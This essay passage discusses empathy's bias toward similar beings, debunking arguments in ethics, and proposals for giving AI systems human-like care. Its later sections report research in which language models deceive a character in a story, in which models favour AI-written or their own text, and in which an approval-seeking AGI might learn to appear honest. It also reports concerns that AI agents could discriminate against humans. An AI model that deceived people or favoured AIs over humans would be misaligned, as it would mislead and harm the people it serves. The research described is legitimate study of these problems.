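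Ingmar Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy*, object that concern and compassion are biased too. People feel more concern and compassion for those they know well, and more for one identifiable victim than for a crowd. The experiments on likeness support this objection. Batson's students were more willing to take shocks for Elaine when they thought she was like them, and they seemed to act out of concern for her.

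Persson and Savulescu also see a contradiction in saying both that empathy motivates people very little and that it leads them to act unfairly. In the experiment they have in mind, people who imagined the feelings of a sick child were more likely to ask for her to move up a waiting list ahead of others in greater need. Empathy must have motivated them to some degree. But asking required no sacrifice from them, and Prinz had said that empathy leads people to help only when helping requires little sacrifice.

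It is less clear that anger at kinds of action would do better. Persson and Savulescu point out that children can learn outrage at people who work on Sundays. To explain why cruelty is wrong and Sunday work isn't, we have to mention a victim. With animals, outrage also depends on how people classify an act, since treatment that counts as cruelty to a dog may count as ordinary farming for a pig.

Betzler (2023), in *How the case against empathy overreaches*, argues that facts about people's capacity for empathy don't by themselves justify conclusions about its proper place in ethics. Even if Bloom and Prinz are right about empathy's biases, it may still be worth keeping if people can correct those biases, or if nothing else would make them care.

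### Directing empathy by reflection

Persson and Savulescu think people can use reason to correct biases in their empathy. They define empathy as imagining another's feeling rather than having it, and point out that people can imagine things deliberately. A man who hears that he may be in severe pain later today worries at once. If the pain is a year away, he hardly thinks about it, but he can reason that it will be just as bad when it comes. He can then make himself imagine it vividly, which may be enough to get him to act.

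Someone repelled by a dirty or deformed stranger can recognise that the stranger's appearance doesn't make his suffering less important, and try to imagine what he feels. Someone faced with a large group can imagine one member's suffering and remind himself that everyone else's is as real. Persson and Savulescu expect such efforts to reduce these biases in empathy without removing them. They think abolishing empathy would be riskier, because torturers and con men often know exactly what their victims feel and don't care.

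Sheng and Han's study gives this some support, since the brain response to white people's pain grew when Chinese participants paid attention to what each person felt. But a stronger brain response doesn't show that people would help, and Persson and Savulescu discuss only humans. They hold that imagining a pain properly requires having felt one like it. A person can probably imagine the pain of a pig with a broken leg, but imagining the suffering of a suffocating fish is much harder. Likeness therefore still limits empathy, even when people direct it deliberately.

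The effort also needs a motive, which Persson and Savulescu suggest may come from a faint automatic response together with reason. Many people have hardly any automatic response to a prawn, but someone who reads that prawns probably feel pain can stop eating them without imagining a prawn's experience. Evidence about sentience similarly led Britain to include every species of shrimp in its animal welfare law.

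Persson and Savulescu could say that such a person has a general concern about suffering, acquired through earlier empathy with people. They may be right, in which case empathy is needed to start moral concern but not to extend it to each new kind of being. Reasoning seems able to extend concern to creatures that arouse little or no sympathy, if the person already cares about suffering. Whether that first concern has to come from empathy is still unknown.

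### Protecting animals because they are "so like us"

Some campaigners ask people to care about animals because the animals resemble humans. The American lawyer Steven Wise founded the Nonhuman Rights Project, which asks courts to free chimpanzees and elephants, arguing that they have a humanlike ability to direct their own lives. In 2022, New York's highest court rejected its case for Happy, an elephant in the Bronx Zoo, by five votes to two.

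The philosopher Martha Nussbaum supported Happy's case but disagrees with this way of arguing, which she calls the "So Like Us" approach in *Justice for Animals* (2023). It ranks animals by how closely they resemble humans, as if humans were the standard for every kind of life, and leaves most animals near the bottom. It also overlooks abilities that humans lack, such as a dolphin's ability to navigate by echoes. Nussbaum thinks that each sentient animal should be able to live the life characteristic of its species, and that wrongfully preventing this is an injustice.

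She hopes that wonder, along with compassion and outrage, will lead people to accept this. Wonder directs attention to the animal itself and doesn't require it to resemble the observer. But whales and tigers inspire a lot of wonder and broiler chickens very little, so relying on wonder could repeat the uneven pattern in conservation spending.

Wise's approach may also be more persuasive, since Bastian and colleagues found that describing animals as similar to humans increased concern for them. Nussbaum's objection is weaker against advocates who use similarity only as evidence that an animal can feel, as the British review of octopuses and crabs did.

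### Whether morally irrelevant causes discredit a judgement

Someone who learns that he ranks seals above chickens because seals have round eyes has a reason to doubt the ranking. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning a debunking argument, and Guy Kahane sets out its general form in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011). One premise is that a belief has a certain cause, and the other is that this cause would have produced the belief whether or not the belief was true. If both premises are true, the belief is unjustified unless the person has another justification for it.

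This doesn't show that the belief is false, since a seal's pain may matter even if someone came to care about it because of the seal's eyes. The argument counts mainly against the judgement that chickens matter less. Some cues are also useful evidence. Although a toy dinosaur can whimper too, an animal that cries out is usually in distress.

Sharon Street applies debunking much more widely in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), where she argues against moral realism, the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks of them. Natural selection has strongly influenced what people value, for example by making them feel they owe more to their own children than to strangers. Other conditions would have produced other values. Darwin suggested that if people grew up like hive bees, unmarried women would consider it a sacred duty to kill their brothers.

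Realists then have to say how selection relates to moral truth. If there is no relation, it would be a remarkable coincidence for selection to have led people to the right values. If they say that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise moral truths, Street replies with a simpler explanation, that ancestors who cared for their children left more descendants, whether or not it was true that they ought to care for them. She thinks reflection can't solve the problem, because people test each moral judgement against others that selection has also influenced. She concludes that value depends on the attitudes of beings who value things. On this view, whether someone has a reason to care about pigs depends on what else they value.

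In *The Objectivity of Ethics and the Unity of Practical Reason* (2012), Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer try to defend one moral principle of the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick against this argument. Sidgwick held that one individual's good is no more important than another's from "the point of view of the universe". Selection is unlikely to have favoured this belief directly, because animals that cared for strangers' young as much as their own would leave fewer offspring. But it could have favoured a general ability to reason, which people now also use for advanced mathematics. De Lazari-Radek and Singer think the same ability lets people grasp Sidgwick's principle. The debunking argument would then discredit favouritism towards one's own family or species, but not impartial concern.

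Kahane replies in *Evolution and Impartiality* (2014) that Sidgwick's principle requires only that people weigh everyone's good equally, without specifying what is good. The belief that pain is bad has an obvious evolutionary explanation, and if that explanation discredits it, impartial people have nothing left to weigh. A defender can answer that anyone in severe pain knows directly that it is bad, without needing an evolved intuition. This is a good answer for one's own pain, but concern for other people's pain needs a further step.

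Impartial concern may also have a cause unrelated to moral truth. In Millidge's theory, some concern for others is a by-product of how brains learn about reward. If the belief that everyone's suffering matters came from this concern, it could be debunked in the same way as the preference for seals.

Other replies defend evolved moral beliefs more generally. In *The Epistemological Challenge to Metanormative Realism* (2010), David Enoch assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection led people to value things that help them survive, so many of their values would be roughly right even if they couldn't detect moral truth. Critics object that he assumes a moral truth in order to defend moral knowledge. In *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking* (2014), Katia Vavova argues that debunkers face a similar problem, because they need some idea of what is right to show that evolved beliefs are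 probably wrong. Setting aside every moral belief would leave them without one, but if they keep some, many evolved beliefs may turn out to be reasonable.

Vavova's reply doesn't undermine the narrower argument about seals and chickens, because that argument still assumes that suffering matters and that the shape of an animal's eyes doesn't, and few people would give up either judgement. Someone who accepts both needs another reason to care less about chickens than about seals, such as evidence that chickens suffer less.

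In *The Human Prejudice* (2006), the British philosopher Bernard Williams argued that people don't have to justify their loyalty to humans from the universe's point of view, because the universe doesn't have one. He imagined wise and well-meaning aliens who decide that the world would be better without humans, and thought it reasonable to ask anyone who agreed with them, "Whose side are you on?" But if that loyalty needs no further justification, the aliens could defend siding with their own kind in the same way.

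## Giving an artificial mind human-like care with a chosen object

Williams's aliens arrive with their loyalties already formed, but engineers who build an artificial mind might be able to choose its loyalties by constructing a social instinct from scratch and directing it at whatever object they want. Nobody has built a machine with anything close to the full human instinct, but researchers have made fairly detailed proposals and experimented with small parts of the problem.

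### A detector that programmers can replace

Byrnes thinks programmers could replace the brain's crude checks for other people with an ordinary classifier, a program that learns from examples to recognise whatever its makers choose. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he also assumes an AGI that learns from rewards, as he thinks the brain does, and programmers who write the rule for giving those rewards.

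The rule first needs access to the AGI's concepts of human feelings. The programmers could give the AGI similar feelings and let it form the concepts from those, as in Byrnes's account of the brain. Or they could let it watch a lot of video, then look inside it to find and label the concepts it has formed, which is the option he leans towards. Next, the AGI has to apply these concepts when it meets or thinks about a person, and this step uses the detector. Finally, the rule has to turn the person's feelings into rewards, positive for pleasure and negative for distress.

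In this design, programmers choose what the AGI cares about, whether or not it resembles the AGI. Byrnes's gut feeling is that they should tune the detector to respond to people but not animals, although the human version seems to respond to some animals too. The AGI would then treat animals well to the extent that people wanted it to, and he thinks people mostly do want this when it requires no sacrifice. People keep hens in cages, which suggests that this condition matters a good deal.

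The detector is probably the easiest part. Labelling the AGI's concepts would be easier with a complete model of human emotions and moods, but Byrnes doesn't know how anyone could produce one soon.

### An avatar, a typist and another AI

Suppose programmers train the detector on recordings of human faces and voices. The AGI then meets a company's sales program, which appears on screen as a smiling woman with a natural voice. The detector fires, and the AGI finds her apparent pleasure rewarding. If the program feels nothing, this is a false positive. Even if the AGI knows that nobody is there, a fixed detector still fires, just as a viewer can flinch at a film they know is fiction. The AGI might even come to prefer avatars to people, because avatars can show pleasure constantly.

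Suppose a man who has been in a car accident types to the AGI for help. His camera and microphone are off, so the detector misses him (a false negative). In Byrnes's scheme, learned predictors could prevent this error. If the AGI has often watched people type, the thought of somebody typing may come to trigger the response without a face or a voice.

Then another AI asks for help in text. It learned to write from people, so its messages read much like the man's, and the predictors that let the AGI care about him will respond to them too. The AGI could end up caring about other AIs because they write like humans, even if it has no preference for beings like itself.

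A stricter detector would mistake fewer programs for people, but even a very accurate one may not be good enough if people are rare among the things the AGI meets. If the AGI deals with 1,000 people and 100,000 programs in a week, a detector that recognises 99 per cent of the people and mistakes 1 per cent of the programs for people will respond to 990 people and 1,000 programs.

Programmers could connect an AGI's caring response to a register of verified people instead of a face or a voice, an option that evolution lacked. That would exclude avatars, as long as nobody tampered with the register, but the AGI might then feel nothing for a refugee without papers.

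### Envy, approval and time with people

In a reply to Decaeneus, Byrnes worried that compassion might be inseparable from feelings such as envy. Elsewhere he guessed that the circuits behind jealousy and compassion hardly overlap, so programmers might be able to weaken jealousy and strengthen compassion. But he also thought that a sense of fairness might grow out of the same reactions as jealousy, in which case an AGI without jealousy might not care about fairness.

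Byrnes has since become more confident about leaving out spite. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* argues that an AGI can and should do without pleasure at an enemy's suffering and the urge to pick fights. This argument relies on the speculative friend-or-enemy setting in his proposed circuit. He still wants to keep what he calls Approval Reward, the pleasure of being well thought of by people one admires, though he thinks that in humans it leads to status-seeking as well as to honesty and respect for norms.

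He wants to keep Approval Reward because sympathy alone could be disastrous. An AGI that wanted only to increase human pleasure might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips, even though its sympathy would be for exactly the beings its designers chose. Approval Reward is supposed to prevent this by making the AGI take pride in respecting what people want. However, an AGI that wants approval may learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest, because people react immediately to how honest it seems.

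Approval might also work only between beings of similar power, who can catch and shame one another. This is close to Decaeneus's concern about creatures much weaker than their carers. But people can feel proud or ashamed before an imagined audience, even a cartoon character, which suggests that some good conduct doesn't depend on the risk of getting caught. Byrnes was undecided for a long time, but now thinks such motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power if, and only if, designers set them up correctly.

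His other early worry was that adult social feelings might need long contact with people. He expects a brain-like AGI to run much faster than a brain, and gives the example of one that gets through 20 years of experience in a week. If its training also required 5,000 hours of live conversation, the conversation alone would take about 30 weeks without a break, and developers might have to repeat the training many times. Byrnes suspects that watching people can replace most of the conversation. He thinks video could teach an AGI sympathy but not the desire for approval, because people in a video can't react to the AGI.

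He thinks upbringing can't replace the instincts. Some people who raised wolves and chimpanzees in loving homes have been badly injured as a result.

### Growing up among other machines

Programmers could imitate evolution instead of writing the detector themselves. They would run many AGIs together in a simulated world and keep the ones whose drives lead them to cooperate. Byrnes argued against this idea in an exchange with Jacob Cannell, who also writes about brains and AI. Byrnes thought that even if the process somehow produced human-like social instincts, the AGIs would direct them at one another and not necessarily at humans.

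Cannell asked how that could happen, since it seemed to require an oddly specific detector that could tell simulated humans from real ones. His simulations would use video game technology and include realistic human characters. He argued that an AGI that grew up among such characters would surely recognise real humans as thinking beings, given how readily people see minds in animals and even in objects.

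Byrnes answered that recognition of this kind is messy. Animals sometimes trigger people's social instincts and sometimes don't, as with people who run factory farms. AGIs that evolved together would presumably have their own rough ways of detecting one another. They might treat humans as members of the group, as outsiders, or as things to which their social instincts didn't apply, and he thought it impossible to predict which.

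They were partly imagining different simulations. If the characters look and talk like people, cues that work inside the simulation should work outside it, as Cannell says. If they are robots that exchange streams of data, there is little reason to expect this. But Cannell's answer shows only that the AGI would recognise humans as thinking beings, not that it would care about them.

The fostered rats are some precedent for an AGI that favours its companions, but rats could acquire and extend such a preference within one lifetime. The bias Byrnes described would be more lasting, because the search would build it into the AGI's drives. Developers who let a search find the detector also give up choosing what the AGI cares about.

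### Bringing human states close to the machine's own

If Millidge's theory is right and concern spills over from a mind's own states to similar ones, designers would need to make the machine's representation of human states close to its representation of its own, because there would be no detector to replace.

In the small model with ten features, the learner gave each feature a weight of −1. Suppose the learner is an AI and "hurt" stands for whatever is bad for it. A second copy of the AI shares all eight descriptive features and scores −9 when something bad happens to it. A human who shares only two, such as using language and having plans, scores −3. On this theory, Decaeneus's worry is justified unless designers can make the AI represent humans and itself as more alike.

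*Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* gives reasons both for and against expecting an AGI to empathise with humans. AGIs will probably learn from human writing, work in settings that humans have made and pursue goals that humans have given them, all of which could bring an AGI's representations of itself and of humans closer together. But an AGI may run across a data centre and be easy to copy, whereas a person has one body and a brain that nobody can duplicate. Millidge suggests choosing training data or a reward model design that helps the reward model generalise to human experience, or editing the world model directly to bring the two representations closer. Developers could then present test situations and measure how strongly the reward model responds.

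One commenter doubted that humans and an AI would have enough in common. A person who has felt pain can empathise with another's pain, but an AI with no body or evolutionary history like ours might do better to model humans separately from itself. Millidge replied that this depends on how the AGI thinks of itself, which in turn depends on how its training data depict AGIs and how developers train it.

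Another commenter pointed out that sharing someone's goals isn't the same as caring about him. Someone who picks up Millidge's fondness for chocolate may want to eat chocolate herself rather than want Millidge to have some, and they will conflict if there is only one bar. Several readers expected strong training to eliminate the spillover, as Byrnes does. Millidge accepted that it probably would, and offered the spillover only as a starting point that designers could strengthen.

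### A robot that changes places with a cat

An early attempt to build something of this kind supplied the change of perspective by hand. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, started from a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learns to predict how much reward will follow from each action. Their Empathic DQN also estimates how well off the program would be, by its own standards, if it and another being swapped places. It then chooses the action with the highest combined value:

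combined value = β × own value + (1 − β) × value in the other's place.

The number β measures selfishness. At 1 the program ignores the other being, and at 0 it considers only the other being. In a made-up example, running over a cat is worth 10 to a robot and would be worth 0 if it were in the cat's place, while steering round the cat is worth 8 from either place. The combined value is 10β for running over the cat and 8 for steering round it, so the robot spares the cat whenever β is below 0.8.

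In the first experiment, a simulated robot shared a small grid with a cat that wandered at random. When the two collided, their positions determined which one was harmed. The robot earned a point for every step it survived, up to 500, and received no penalty for harming the cat. Less selfish robots harmed the cat less often. They also took longer to learn to survive, because the cat was the only danger on the grid and a selfish robot could remove it. But they eventually learned to stay safe without harming the cat.

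The second experiment had a robot, a simulated human and nine batteries. Each agent's first battery was worth 1 point, its second 0.9, and so on. An agent that took all nine would get 5.4 points, whereas a split of five and four would give the two agents 7.4 in total. The division was most equal when β was 0.5, and at 0.25 the robot took fewer batteries than the human.

The programmers chose the cat as the object of care, and the method did not require it to resemble the robot. The method also avoids Byrnes's objection about tofu. The network that estimates rewards trains only on the robot's own experience, so it never learns that harm to the cat doesn't reduce the robot's reward.

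The program still depends on likeness in another way, because it assumes that whatever is good for it is good for the other. This was true in the experiments, where the cat and robot could hurt each other in the same way and the human valued batteries exactly as the robot did. Bussmann and colleagues acknowledge that it often isn't true, since a robot may gain from plugging itself into a wall socket while a cat would not, but they did not test such a case. A robot that followed the formula could therefore endanger a cat it cared about. Schwitzgebel finds the same weakness in the Golden Rule.

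The paper suggests that a robot could infer others' preferences from their behaviour, or that others could signal when they had been harmed. The program also had help that a real robot would lack. It had a record of which square held the other being, and could compute the view from there even when the cat was out of sight.

### Training a model to treat Bob as itself

In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) directly changed the internal activity of language models, the programs behind chatbots. They took the idea from the perception-action model and from brain scans of extreme altruists, which show more overlap than usual between responses to their own distress and responses to other people's.

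Researchers gave three language models a story in which the model and a burglar called Bob both want to steal the more expensive of two objects. The model is told which room holds that object, but Bob is not, and he asks the model where to go. Sending him to the cheaper object counts as deception. The researchers then trained each model on pairs of prompts, one about suggesting a room to itself and one about suggesting a room to Bob. The training reduced the average squared difference between the activity that the two prompts produced in one layer. It included no examples of honest answers, but a model would presumably direct itself to the expensive object, so if it processes Bob's question in the same way, it should direct him there too.

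The table shows how often each model deceived Bob. The last two columns come from stories that weren't used in training. Before training, all three models were deceptive at least 98 per cent of the time in these stories.

| Model | Before training | When told to be honest | After training | "Escape room" after training | "Treasure hunt" after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% | 59.2% | 99.7% |
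| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 100% | 100% | 9.4% | 6.6% | 0% |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100% | 100% | 2.7% | 0.5% | 0% |

The effect was large and carried over well to new stories in the two bigger models, but Mistral hardly changed in the treasure hunt. On a general test of ability scored out of 10, Mistral's score stayed level and the other two models' scores fell by 0.4 to 0.5 points. The models could still tell themselves apart from Bob. When a model and Bob had seen an object in different places, the model correctly said where Bob thought it was at least 95 per cent of the time.

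It is less certain that overlap caused the honesty. In Gemma, the team first measured overlap across the whole model and found no change. They then measured a different set of layers and found an increase. The starting figures also vary between versions of the work. The abstract of a workshop paper with the same title, *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, reports that Mistral's deception rate fell from 95.2 to 15.9 per cent.

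The team also trained a simulated agent to lure another agent towards a false target. Overlap training made it behave more like an agent that had never had a reason to deceive, even though it still received rewards for deception. A harder test would be to stop the overlap training and keep the rewards. If Byrnes is right about ordinary learning, the agent should gradually learn to distinguish itself from the other agent again.

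A more basic problem is that these experiments measured deception, not a lack of care. Telling a burglar where the valuables are is honest, but it doesn't help their owner. Bob also has the same goal as the model, so an answer that suits the model suits him too, as with the robot and the batteries. A stronger test of care would give Bob different needs and require the model to give something up to meet them.

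Carauleanu and colleagues acknowledge that their stories were simple, and propose tests on models that hide their intentions over long periods. They also suggest increasing the overlap between how a model represents its own preferences and how it represents its user's, which would come closer to what Millidge describes.

### Whether language models favour their own kind

Tests of whether existing language models favour other AIs give only indirect evidence about human instincts, and weak evidence about a future AGI that had those instincts. The models learn from human text rather than from innate drives, and developers then train them further to give the answers the developers want.

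In *AI-AI Bias* (2024; revised version in *PNAS*, 2025), Walter Laurito and colleagues had models choose between products, and between scientific papers, based on descriptions written by people or by other models. The models mostly chose the items that a model had described. Laurito and colleagues warn that AI agents with power over purchases or jobs might discriminate against humans in general. That could do real harm, whatever its cause. But preferring a description isn't the same as caring about its author, and models may write the sort of polished prose that models rate highly.

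If models favoured model-written text because it resembled themselves, each should have an extra preference for its own text. Counting how often a model picks its own text won't show this, because some models write more appealing text than others. Suppose model A chooses A's descriptions over human ones 80 per cent of the time and B's 70 per cent, while model B chooses A's 75 per cent of the time and B's 65. Both prefer A's writing by ten points, so neither favours its own. If A instead chose its own 90 per cent of the time, it would prefer its own writing by 20 points, ten more than B does. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) compared models this way using data from Laurito's team and found no detectable extra preference for a model's own text.

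Other tests have also found that language models favour their own writing. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng reported that models that were better at recognising their own summaries also favoured them more. Koki Wataoka and colleagues offered a simpler explanation in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024). They found that models gave higher marks to text they could easily predict, whether or not they had written it. A model can usually predict its own text easily, so it may favour that text because it is familiar rather than because it is its own.

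*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) tested for self-preference using names instead of samples of writing. Models that could identify themselves tended to associate their own name with good things more than they did a rival's. When the researchers told a model that it was the rival, the preference weakened and in some cases reversed. The same pattern appeared in four other models.

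So the preference partly follows how the model identifies itself, as a "like me" rule would. However, a single instruction redirected it, so in these models it is much less fixed than a person's sense of identity. Associating a name with good words is also very different from making a sacrifice for whoever has that name.

Models also seem to have picked up human attitudes to animals. For *Speciesism in AI* (2025), Monika Jotautaitė, Lucius Caviola and colleagues gave language models about a thousand statements to judge, along with some questions that psychologists ask people. The models could recognise speciesist statements but rarely condemned them. In direct choices, they were more likely than people to save one human over several animals. But when a human and an animal had equal mental capacities, the models showed no preference for the human, whereas the adults in Caviola's sinking-boat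 studies did.

The models also often produced justifications for harming farmed animals but refused to do so for other animals. Since the models don't eat pork and are no more like dogs than pigs, they most likely learned the distinction from text by people who make it.
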